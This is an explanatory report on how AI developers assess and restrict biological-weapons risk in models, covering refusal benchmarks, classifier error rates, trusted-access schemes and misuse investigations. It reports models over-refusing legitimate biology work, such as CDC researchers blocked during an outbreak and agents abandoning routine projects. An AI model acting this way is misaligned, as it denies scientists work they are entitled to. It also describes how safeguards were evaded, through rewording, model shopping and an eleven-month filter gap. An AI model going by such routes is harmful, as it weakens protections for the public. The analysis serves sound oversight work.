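| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stricter safeguards (ASL-3) | It could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | Precaution without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning model) | Treated as High | The same precaution as for ChatGPT agent |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached | An early warning, with extra safeguards |
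| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | It could help novices but not replace leading specialists |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 | It saved time, but the plans were not feasible enough |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High, below Critical | It met High; preparation for Critical had begun |

### Who decides, and who can object

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decisions. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who has the final say on the group's recommendations. The group tries to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible. Leadership can reject them or decide without the group, so the group has no power to delay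 a launch.

Under the framework, only OpenAI's board of directors can overrule leadership, either by reversing a decision or by requiring a different course of action. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. The group may seek an opinion from an independent expert, but it doesn't have to.

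Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The main outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. These measures help the trust find out whether a decision was sound, but do not let it veto a release.

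Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, and since February 2026 they can also raise a question informally before making a report. The company has sometimes disclosed its own lapses. In October 2024 it said it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it considered the resulting risk minimal.

At both companies, people who want to release the model also choose most of the people who judge it. The judgements can still be right, and thezvi, a frequent critic, thinks Anthropic's process usually leads to good decisions. But an employee who disagrees with the conclusion can only object and hope that a board or a trust takes up the complaint.

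### When competitors do not follow

A developer may also decide that a model has crossed a threshold but require weaker safeguards than planned because a rival has released an equally dangerous model. OpenAI's framework allows this if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

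The argument for such a clause is that a restriction achieves little if a dangerous model is already available elsewhere, yet it still burdens legitimate users. But having to stay more protective than a careless rival is a weak constraint. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could in principle fall to 25% and still be more protective. The main limit therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. An attacker who can already use one poorly safeguarded model also gains something from a second, because the two may make different mistakes.

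In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its unilateral pledge to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever other developers do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but it does not regard the goals as hard commitments.

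Anthropic said it changed its policy because the evidence on biology was too ambiguous to persuade others, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". It argues that openly changing the policy was more honest than defining the higher safety levels in a way that made them easy to meet.

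That is a fair reply to the charge of deception, but it does not restore the requirement to pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, as any company is. A pledge to pause matters when a company would rather continue, and in that case the old text required a pause, while the new text leaves the decision to Anthropic. A finding that a model had reached CB-2 would therefore have less automatic effect than before.

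### Would any result trigger CB-2?

thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but calls Anthropic's borderline assessments "a function of vibes". The company gathers data, sees that the numbers have gone up and decides whether they have gone up enough. He wants to know which higher number would have changed the verdict. The estimate of time saved illustrates his worry. It rose by a factor of about 1.8 between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Two more increases of that size would bring it to 48 working days, and at each step Anthropic could describe the change as a modest improvement on the last model.

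Outside reviewers of the previous model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had similar concerns. They also agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not reach CB-2, but thought the conclusion relied too heavily on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the relevant exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers could find no automated test for CB-2 introduced since May 2026.

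The reviewers also suspected that one of the existing automated tests, which involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the task. The model had a two-hour limit on tool use and an allowance of one million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic could settle this point cheaply by rerunning the task with larger budgets and publishing how the score changes.

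Anthropic has set no score for CB-2, as critics say, but a model could still trigger it. The threshold concerns whether a model could replace a leading specialist, and Anthropic's evidence is that its model falls short because it misjudges which ideas are new and which technical details matter. If a model made those judgements reliably and its users wrote plans that specialists considered feasible, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the model was below the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would act at a feasibility score of 5, 7 or 9.

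Developers have good reasons not to rely on a fixed score. OpenAI set its indicative threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test at 31%, and models passed it long before anyone had shown that they could help a novice in a laboratory. A company bound by that number alone would have had to act on the results of a written exam. It could also fail to act if a model became dangerous in a way that the test does not cover.

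Numerical thresholds can also be disputed, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which refers to a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI had sped up progress inside Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, although the estimate concerned a later internal model. When METR refitted its calculation 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Anthropic did not count Mythos 5.2 as meeting the threshold, and thezvi objected that the company could not rule out that it did. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

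The number did, however, let critics compare METR's estimate with the company's own threshold and point to the part of the interval above it. Nobody can do this for CB-2, where even a well-informed critic can say only that the latest increase seems small.

Anthropic could set a numerical threshold and still use its judgement. Before testing a model, it could state a result that would count as crossing CB-2 unless the company published a convincing reason why not. This might be a feasibility score close to that of a team that included a leading specialist, with enough graders that one generous or harsh grader would not decide the outcome. OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High already work somewhat like this. If the test was flawed, Anthropic could avoid a wrong decision by explaining the flaw, but it would have to do so publicly, after the result had gone against it. thezvi doubts that the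 present method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. Stating a result in advance would not make the exercises more sensitive, but it would make any jump they detected harder to explain away.

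## Restricting the model, and what the restrictions cost

A developer that treats a model as having reached a threshold can still release it with added safeguards. OpenAI adapted these safeguards to each of its three GPT-5.6 models. Developers train models to refuse, run classifiers, act against users' accounts, protect the models' weights and offer trusted access to vetted organisations. These measures also keep some useful biological information from people with good reasons to ask for it.

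### What each safeguard stops

In refusal training, the developer gives the model examples of dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. The model learns to decline most direct requests of this kind, and it can decline one part of a request while helping with the rest. But it cannot verify who is asking, and rewording a request may change its answer. Refusals can also weaken from one checkpoint to the next, as they did in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

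Classifiers run outside the model, so a developer can update them without retraining it, or switch them off for a tester, as OpenAI did when SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. They also add a second barrier when refusal training fails. But they tend to react to wording, so they can block harmless work that uses alarming terms and miss a hazard that only becomes clear from analysing the data.

A developer can also suspend or ban a user. Staff who review an account can see a pattern over weeks that no single request reveals. The suspension or ban usually comes after the user has received some answers, and a banned user can turn to another company. Anthropic's report on the scientists it blocked in September 2026 covered five cases. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily, in the absence of legal guardrails, so another developer could have left the same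 accounts open.

All of these controls depend on the developer keeping the model's weights to itself. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without classifiers or account checks and train it to stop refusing. Developers therefore limit which staff and machines can reach the weights. These limits don't hinder outside researchers, but they may not stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic has cited a finding that no company can currently guarantee security against such hackers.

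Trusted access loosens the restrictions for vetted organisations, which lets the developer keep stricter rules for everyone else. The arrangement depends on the developer vetting organisations well and on those organisations controlling who uses the model.

Steph Guerra said in an interview published by RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Such a state has its own scientists and may be able to train or steal a model.

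### Drawing the line with BioTIER

Refusal training and classifiers both need a rule about which biology is too dangerous to discuss. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed rule. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts for the benchmark, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
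|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of topics with the highest potential for catastrophic misuse | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research methods with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers under institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, plus general or well-known information about risky subjects | Everyone |

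The top tier is the largest in the benchmark but covers a tiny fraction of biology. The open tier deliberately includes difficult cases, and ten of its 24 themes are close to the boundary. A model that answers questions about plant cells but refuses a general question about biosafety would lose points on this tier.

Each model receives two scores. BioTIER-refuse is the share of the 398 prompts in the upper two tiers that the model refuses, and BioTIER-permit is the share of the 144 open prompts that it answers. Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times. They counted a response as an answer if it contained the substance of what the user wanted, even with warnings attached. They did not check whether the answers were correct or useful.

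A model for the general public should ideally score 100% on both. A trusted access model should refuse the 249 prompts in the top tier but answer the 149 in the middle one, so its ideal BioTIER-refuse score is 62.6%.

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers and found that refusal rates on BioTIER-refuse differed by more than 90 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The order was nearly reversed on BioTIER-permit. DeepSeek-V3.1, like most models, answered almost everything, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the 144 open prompts, refusing about 34. Its mistakes were concentrated in the themes close to the boundary. Anthropic's models also refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models, which mainly refused practical ones.

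These results suggest that safety and usefulness trade off, but not at a fixed rate. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's BioTIER-refuse score rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its BioTIER-permit score changed by no more than about two points. Google was evidently able to block more hazardous requests without blocking many more harmless ones. Developers whose models already refuse 95% of hazardous prompts may have to block more harmless ones to improve further, because the hazardous prompts that still get through are probably harder to tell apart from legitimate ones.

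### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models distinguish dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. A refusal rate alone can't show this, because a model that refused every question would have a perfect one. The benchmark has 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. Within a set, the task stays the same and only the biological target changes: the first is a harmless human protein, the second is a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third is a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Because the tasks are equally technical, differences in refusals within a set should reflect the target.

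Weidener and colleagues use a statistic called Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that answers everything. A model that refuses only the dual-use prompts scores 1.

Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest. Each tier contains a third of the prompts, so a model that refuses 95% of them must refuse at least 85% of the benign ones, even if it refuses all the others. Its *J* is therefore at most 0.15. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the best *J*, 0.787. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, although the model was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

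A simple refusal rate also doesn't measure partial help. Nine of the 18 frontier models often answered dual-use prompts with caveats or with parts left out. Such an answer could be a sensible compromise or could still be dangerous despite its caveats, depending on what the model left out.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole tasks instead of single questions. The agents received 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard they could find only by analysing the attached data. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Almost every combination refused the routine tasks at a higher rate than the hazardous ones.

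The providers' filters caused most of these refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Models that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to the vocabulary of the requests. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when the models were simply told to do them. The gain is small, and it is preliminary because the filters blocked many tasks before the models could consider them.

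The two benchmarks also differ on what a model should refuse. In RefusalBench, designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin counts as dual-use, so a refusal improves *J*. In BioSecBench-Refusal, designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin counts as routine because it resembles antivenom development. RefusalBench sorts its prompts by target, whereas a biosecurity expert would also consider what the user wants to do to the target. A high *J* is therefore good evidence that a model can identify dangerous targets, but weaker evidence that it can identify dangerous intentions.

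Companies that build research assistants on top of another developer's model face a further complication. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separates the refusals that come from the provider from those added later. If a provider refuses a share *P* of legitimate requests and the company's own filter stops a share *D* of the rest, users lose

*P* + (1 − *P*)*D*

of their legitimate requests, which can never be less than *P*. On a set of legitimate biology questions, *P* was 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but zero for Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini. A company that built its assistant on Opus 4.8 could not have reduced refusals on those questions below a third, however lenient its own filter.

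### Rare attackers among millions of users

Even an accurate classifier will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones if attackers are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot receives ten million biology requests in a month and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones would block 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones.

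| | Malicious requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | 99,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 9,899,901 |

Only about one blocked request in 1,000 is malicious. If π is the share of requests that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, the malicious share of all blocked requests is

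π*s* / [π*s* + (1 − π)*f*]

Because very few requests are malicious (π is tiny), the share of blocked requests that are malicious depends mainly on *f*, the rate at which the classifier blocks legitimate requests. For that share to reach half, the classifier could wrongly block only about one legitimate request in 100,000.

A developer can block fewer legitimate requests by running a second, more careful check on those the first classifier flags. If the second check confirms 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly confirms 2% of the legitimate ones, the developer blocks 94 malicious requests and about 2,000 legitimate ones, and six malicious requests get through instead of one. In practice the reduction in blocked legitimate requests would be smaller, because the second check is likely to misclassify many of the same requests as the first. OpenAI runs additional safety checks on sensitive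 biological queries, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

Blocking can still be justified despite these false alarms, because a wrongly blocked request may delay a scientist by ten minutes, while a missed one could in the worst case contribute to a catastrophe. Automatic bans are harder to justify. A biologist who sends 50 requests through the first classifier has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A company that banned people after a single alarm would lose many of the biologists who use its model, so it needs repeated signs of misuse or a human review before it bans anyone.

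Error rates on the benchmarks were much higher than the 1% in this example. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused almost a quarter of BioTIER's open prompts. But evaluators fill these benchmarks with borderline questions, and most people's biology questions are probably much easier to classify. Only the developers have the traffic data needed to calculate the error rate in actual use.

### What researchers lose

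Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public-health agency in the United States, during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends reported that the researchers were trying to work with information about a pathogen. During an outbreak, the people with the most urgent questions have to name a dangerous virus and ask for details about it, so a filter that reacts to those words will block them when their work is most useful.

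The account is second-hand and does not establish how much work the researchers lost, but it is consistent with the benchmark results, in which Anthropic's models were among the strictest. According to the same investigation, OpenAI's executives were reluctant to have their models refuse many biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the models. That reluctance also serves OpenAI's commercial interests, since the drug researchers work for paying customers.

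Refusals are more disruptive when an agent does the work. A chatbot user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a refusal partway through an automated project can end it. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six frontier models refused every task. Even occasional refusals can stop most projects. If a project has 20 steps, the agent has an independent 5% chance of refusing each one, and any refusal ends the project, about 36% of projects will finish.

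Developers can send a request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. Anthropic did this with Fable, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 has its own strict safeguards, so it may still refuse some of them.

No one has yet measured how much these restrictions hinder science overall. Refusal rates count blocked requests, but a blocked request might briefly delay one scientist and lead another to abandon a project. Marshall and colleagues plan to examine what information legitimate users lose when models refuse open prompts. It would also be useful to track what researchers do after a refusal. If many of them switch to a model with weaker safeguards, the stricter developer will have lost customers with little improvement in safety.

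### A second version for vetted organisations

OpenAI and Anthropic now try to avoid some of the drawbacks of these restrictions by releasing two versions of a model. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra for general use and GPT-Rosalind-6 to vetted organisations. Anthropic similarly offers Claude Fable for general use and Claude Mythos to vetted organisations.

OpenAI launched the Rosalind series in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three conditions:

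- The organisation must be doing legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit.
- It must have appropriate governance, compliance and controls against misuse.
- It must limit access to approved users in secure, well-managed environments.

Organisations apply through a qualification and safety review. Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI later opened the scheme to eligible organisations worldwide, and on 11 September 2026 it ended the research preview. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a workspace that OpenAI manages for qualified organisations without a business account, which removes one obstacle for smaller institutes. A related programme, Rosalind Biodefense, is for vetted developers of tools against biological threats. OpenAI has also extended access to selected public-health and defence partners in the American and allied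 governments.

In the invented example, if 80% of the legitimate requests came from vetted organisations and moved to the trusted version, the first classifier would wrongly block about 20,000 requests on the public model instead of 100,000. The remaining false alarms would affect students, independent researchers and laboratories that cannot meet the conditions. A small university in a poor country may do valuable work on a local disease but have no compliance department to satisfy OpenAI's second condition. If the developer made the public model stricter because vetted researchers could use the trusted version, these people would be worse off.

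Vetting has weaknesses too. Marshall and colleagues list shared passwords, impersonation, uneven oversight between institutions, and the difficulty of verifying a person's intentions as well as their identity. The scientists Anthropic blocked in September illustrate the last problem, since their scientific training did not make their use of Claude safe. A trusted access scheme therefore still needs some classifiers and account checks, and a way to remove an organisation whose controls fail.

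Guerra favours managed access over blanket prohibitions and cites human genome data, which researchers can use under controls that protect privacy and security. The comparison supports the idea that science can work with access controls, but it is less helpful for judging users' intent. A genome archive mainly has to protect the people whose data it holds, whereas a biology model might help its user harm anyone.

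### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards fail for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Users run the model on their own computers, so their requests do not pass through the developer's classifiers and the developer has no account to close. The downloaded copy still has its refusal training, but the user can remove it. In a 2026 study, RAND tested several open-weight models and found them comparable in capability to frontier models, with safeguards that were cheap and easy to remove.

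Many open-weight models refuse little to begin with. The strictest open-weight model in Marshall and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398, and combining the answers of six permissive models raised the total only to 388. A person refused by one chatbot can try another, a threat Marshall and colleagues call "model shopping". A leading model's strictness then matters only to the extent that it would give better answers than the permissive models.

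Restricting a closed model delays wide access to its abilities only until open models catch up. Marshall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed models by about four months. If the same lag applies in biology, a restriction would give governments and DNA suppliers about four months that they could use to strengthen other defences.

Leaving the most dangerous material out of the training data is one precaution that stays in place after someone downloads the model. Marshall and colleagues recommend it for the top BioTIER tier. A model cannot repeat a protocol it never learned, but a user who has the missing material could add it, and a capable model might work out part of the protocol from ordinary biology. Researchers are also trying to build safeguards that resist tampering, but Guerra says it is unclear whether they will ever succeed.

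Open release has advantages. Guerra calls open-weight models a central part of the AI ecosystem because they support open research and let organisations run their own systems without relying on another company. A hospital could use one without sending patient data to an outside provider. Scientists can examine how the model works and adapt it to their field, and no company can refuse them access because it decides they do not qualify. For a small laboratory that does not meet OpenAI's conditions, an open model may be the only capable one available.

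Supporters of open models can also argue that information is a small part of an attack. This is a reasonable objection to treating every open model as a disaster, but it applies equally to closed models, so anyone who relies on it should also accept looser rules for ChatGPT and Claude. But developers cannot recall an open model, so before release they should judge it by its helpful-only scores, assuming that some users will remove the refusals.

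Restrictions on models are only one part of the strategy that RAND proposed in August 2026. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures, which also aim to disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. DNA suppliers can screen an order whether the buyer used Claude, an open-weight model or no AI.

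## Watching for misuse and testing again after release

A test before release covers one version of a model, with safeguards and tools that can change later. After launching Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then retrained the classifier to block fewer harmless requests and checked that it would still generally stop harmful and dual-use research. The original scores also understate what customers can do if a developer adds protein-design software to a chatbot after testing it without that software.

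Real users also behave differently from testers. One researcher whose account Anthropic closed in 2026 had worked with Claude for several weeks and exchanged thousands of messages, while SecureBio had 18 days for its whole assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. Other users combined models from several companies, getting answers from one that another had refused to give. No test of a single model would reveal this.

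### Repeating a test after release

SecureBio, an outside organization, now tracks changes in models' safeguards by regularly rerunning BioTIER, its test of whether models refuse hazardous biology prompts and answer ordinary ones. Most models' scores hardly changed between early October and early November 2026, but the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 changed considerably.

Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 open prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, an increase of about 28 prompts. It still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on the 398 hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% over the month, or roughly 34 fewer refusals. It already answered nearly all the open prompts, so the looser safeguards helped its legitimate users very little.

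SecureBio attributes both changes to the developers' filters, because the number of requests blocked outside the model had changed. The prompts were the same each time, so easier questions cannot explain the results. Anthropic also wrote in a November system card that it had continued to reduce false alarms. By then, the October score for Opus 5.5 overstated how much its safeguards hindered scientists, and the October score for Grok 4.7 overstated how much protection its safeguards gave.

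When a model's refusals change, developers need to retest its safeguards, but not necessarily its biological ability. They mostly repeat capability tests when they release a new model or a new version of an old one. OpenAI did so for GPT-Rosalind-6, even though it had the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also reassesses its models on a schedule, with a risk report every three to six months, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026).

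Scheduled tests can miss a sudden change between reports, so a developer should also repeat capability tests when a product gains a tool relevant to biology, or when users do something that earlier tests suggested they could not.

### From a blocked request to a closed account

Between tests, developers learn about risk by watching how people use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an investigation that began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research that could have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. Staff who reviewed the request saw that the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

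The classifier had blocked every exchange related to the request, but staff investigated further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities.

The operator returned within days and later registered accounts under new identities. The platform also began sending biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Bans alone therefore achieve little against a determined group, and sharing the findings with other developers may do more good.

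Developers also ban people by mistake. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans for all kinds of misuse and reversed about 1,700, or 3%. The 3% doesn't measure how often bans are wrong, because some people never appeal and Anthropic judges the appeals itself.

Staff can use what they learn from investigations to improve the automatic checks. In a passage of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduced on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic promises to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, incidents, red teaming and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses.

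Staff can review a conversation only if the company has a record of it. Some customers use services with "zero data retention", which keep no record of what people ask. The chikungunya platform used one to hide its users' requests. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology will require some data retention, as well as checks on users and their institutions. These measures would reduce privacy for legitimate researchers, who may have good reasons to keep unpublished work confidential.

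### What disclosed cases can show

The chikungunya investigation is one of five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In all five, people hid that they were in countries where the company does not offer Claude.

| Research | What Claude helped with | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Editing research documents, after the original request failed | Blocked the original request |
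| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | A complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, since the proposal focused on weakening a virus |
| Animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | A catalogue of venom molecules and a program to improve them | Mostly allowed it |
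| Toxins, for a national research programme | Redesigning toxins and writing progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

The classifier allowed most of the venom and toxin work because Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe. It was not designed to judge whether a specialist's new compound is a medicine or a poison. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably do both, and that trusted access is the safest way to offer advanced biology capabilities.

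Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. Hiding their country is weak evidence of bad intent, because any scientist in an unsupported region has to hide it to use Claude, even for vaccine research. The toxin researcher also asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. This request is more suspicious, though it could be ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

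Even sincere scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

Some users state a harmful aim openly. In September 2026 Google reported that someone had asked Gemini for a complete technical guide to making weaponised biological agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). Such a request is better evidence of intent, although a tester or prankster might also send one. Anthropic thinks people who make openly malicious requests are probably not very sophisticated.

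None of these cases measures uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without the model. Anthropic judged that Claude's help in the bird flu case was limited and mainly clerical, but the company was assessing its own product. In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude's hour of drafting probably saved the applicant considerable time. That does not show that the experiments would work or that the applicant could not have written the proposal alone.

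A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks discusses the five cases alongside the Active Site trial, in which chatbots did not significantly raise novices' overall success in the laboratory. The researcher argues that an AI-designed virus would still need a trained technician to make it, but also notes that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The users in Anthropic's cases were trained scientists, so a trial with novices is weak evidence of how much Claude could help them.

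The cases also can't be used to estimate how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose notable examples from the activity it had detected. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes these efforts as potentially concerning, but Anthropic wrote that most were ordinary civilian science.

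The ChatGPT users whom the Wall Street Journal described in July 2026 may have been less expert. According to Digital Trends, hundreds of people began asking about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025. Biology and terrorism experts later read some of the conversations and judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges.

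As with expert red teaming, accurate answers do not prove uplift. Nor do the questions prove intent, because a novelist and a would-be poisoner might ask the same thing, and only the rest of the conversation or the account's history might distinguish them.

### Eleven months without a classifier

Monitoring can reveal misuse only in the traffic it covers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the company's biological safeguards had not covered a large group of people working on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers.

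According to The Next Web, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through these platforms from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with the safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so reviewers received no alerts. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even a CB-1 threat actor, the less skilled kind of attacker in its policy. Before April 2026, such a person could probably have been hired by one of the vendors.

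*Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the gap only in April 2026. Its first risk report, published two months earlier, had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web does not explain what led to the discovery.

Because there were no alerts to consult, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

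| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found a few conversations with possible dual-use content but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

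That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could check this by taking red-teaming exercises in which people had deliberately asked for dangerous biology and counting how many the model failed to flag. The sample of 30 is also small. Even if none of the 30 was harmful, up to about 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts could have been, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker hired as a red-teamer would have been especially hard to spot, because dangerous questions were part of the job.

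Anthropic corrected its February report, raising its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. Clubic reports that the company now rates the risk from chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible. Anthropic also said that, after finding this gap, it considers other undetected problems of the same kind more likely.

Anthropic had already learned of another problem on the same platforms in April 2026, when an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the unauthorised access had been possible for several weeks.

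thezvi agrees that the possibility of other gaps is the main worry. If someone claimed to have defeated Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that the person had gone around them.

A classifier's accuracy can therefore give a misleading picture of the protection it provides. If *c* is the share of dangerous requests that reach the classifier and *s* is the share of those that it catches, the developer blocks

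*c* × *s*

of all dangerous requests. With invented figures, a classifier that catches 99% of the requests it sees but sees only 90% of them blocks 89% overall. Improving its accuracy to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point, while covering the remaining traffic would add about ten. The share of all traffic that a classifier covers is also a poor estimate of *c*, because attackers who know about a gap will use it.

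Accuracy tests usually send prompts to a classifier that is switched on, so they cannot detect routes where it is off. SecureBio's BioTIER runs have a similar limit because they measure how models respond to SecureBio, not to a contractor on an internal platform. A developer can check that the classifier covers every product, vendor platform and internal tool by regularly sending each one a harmless request that should trigger a block. The developer can also compare the number of requests a model answered with the number the classifier examined.

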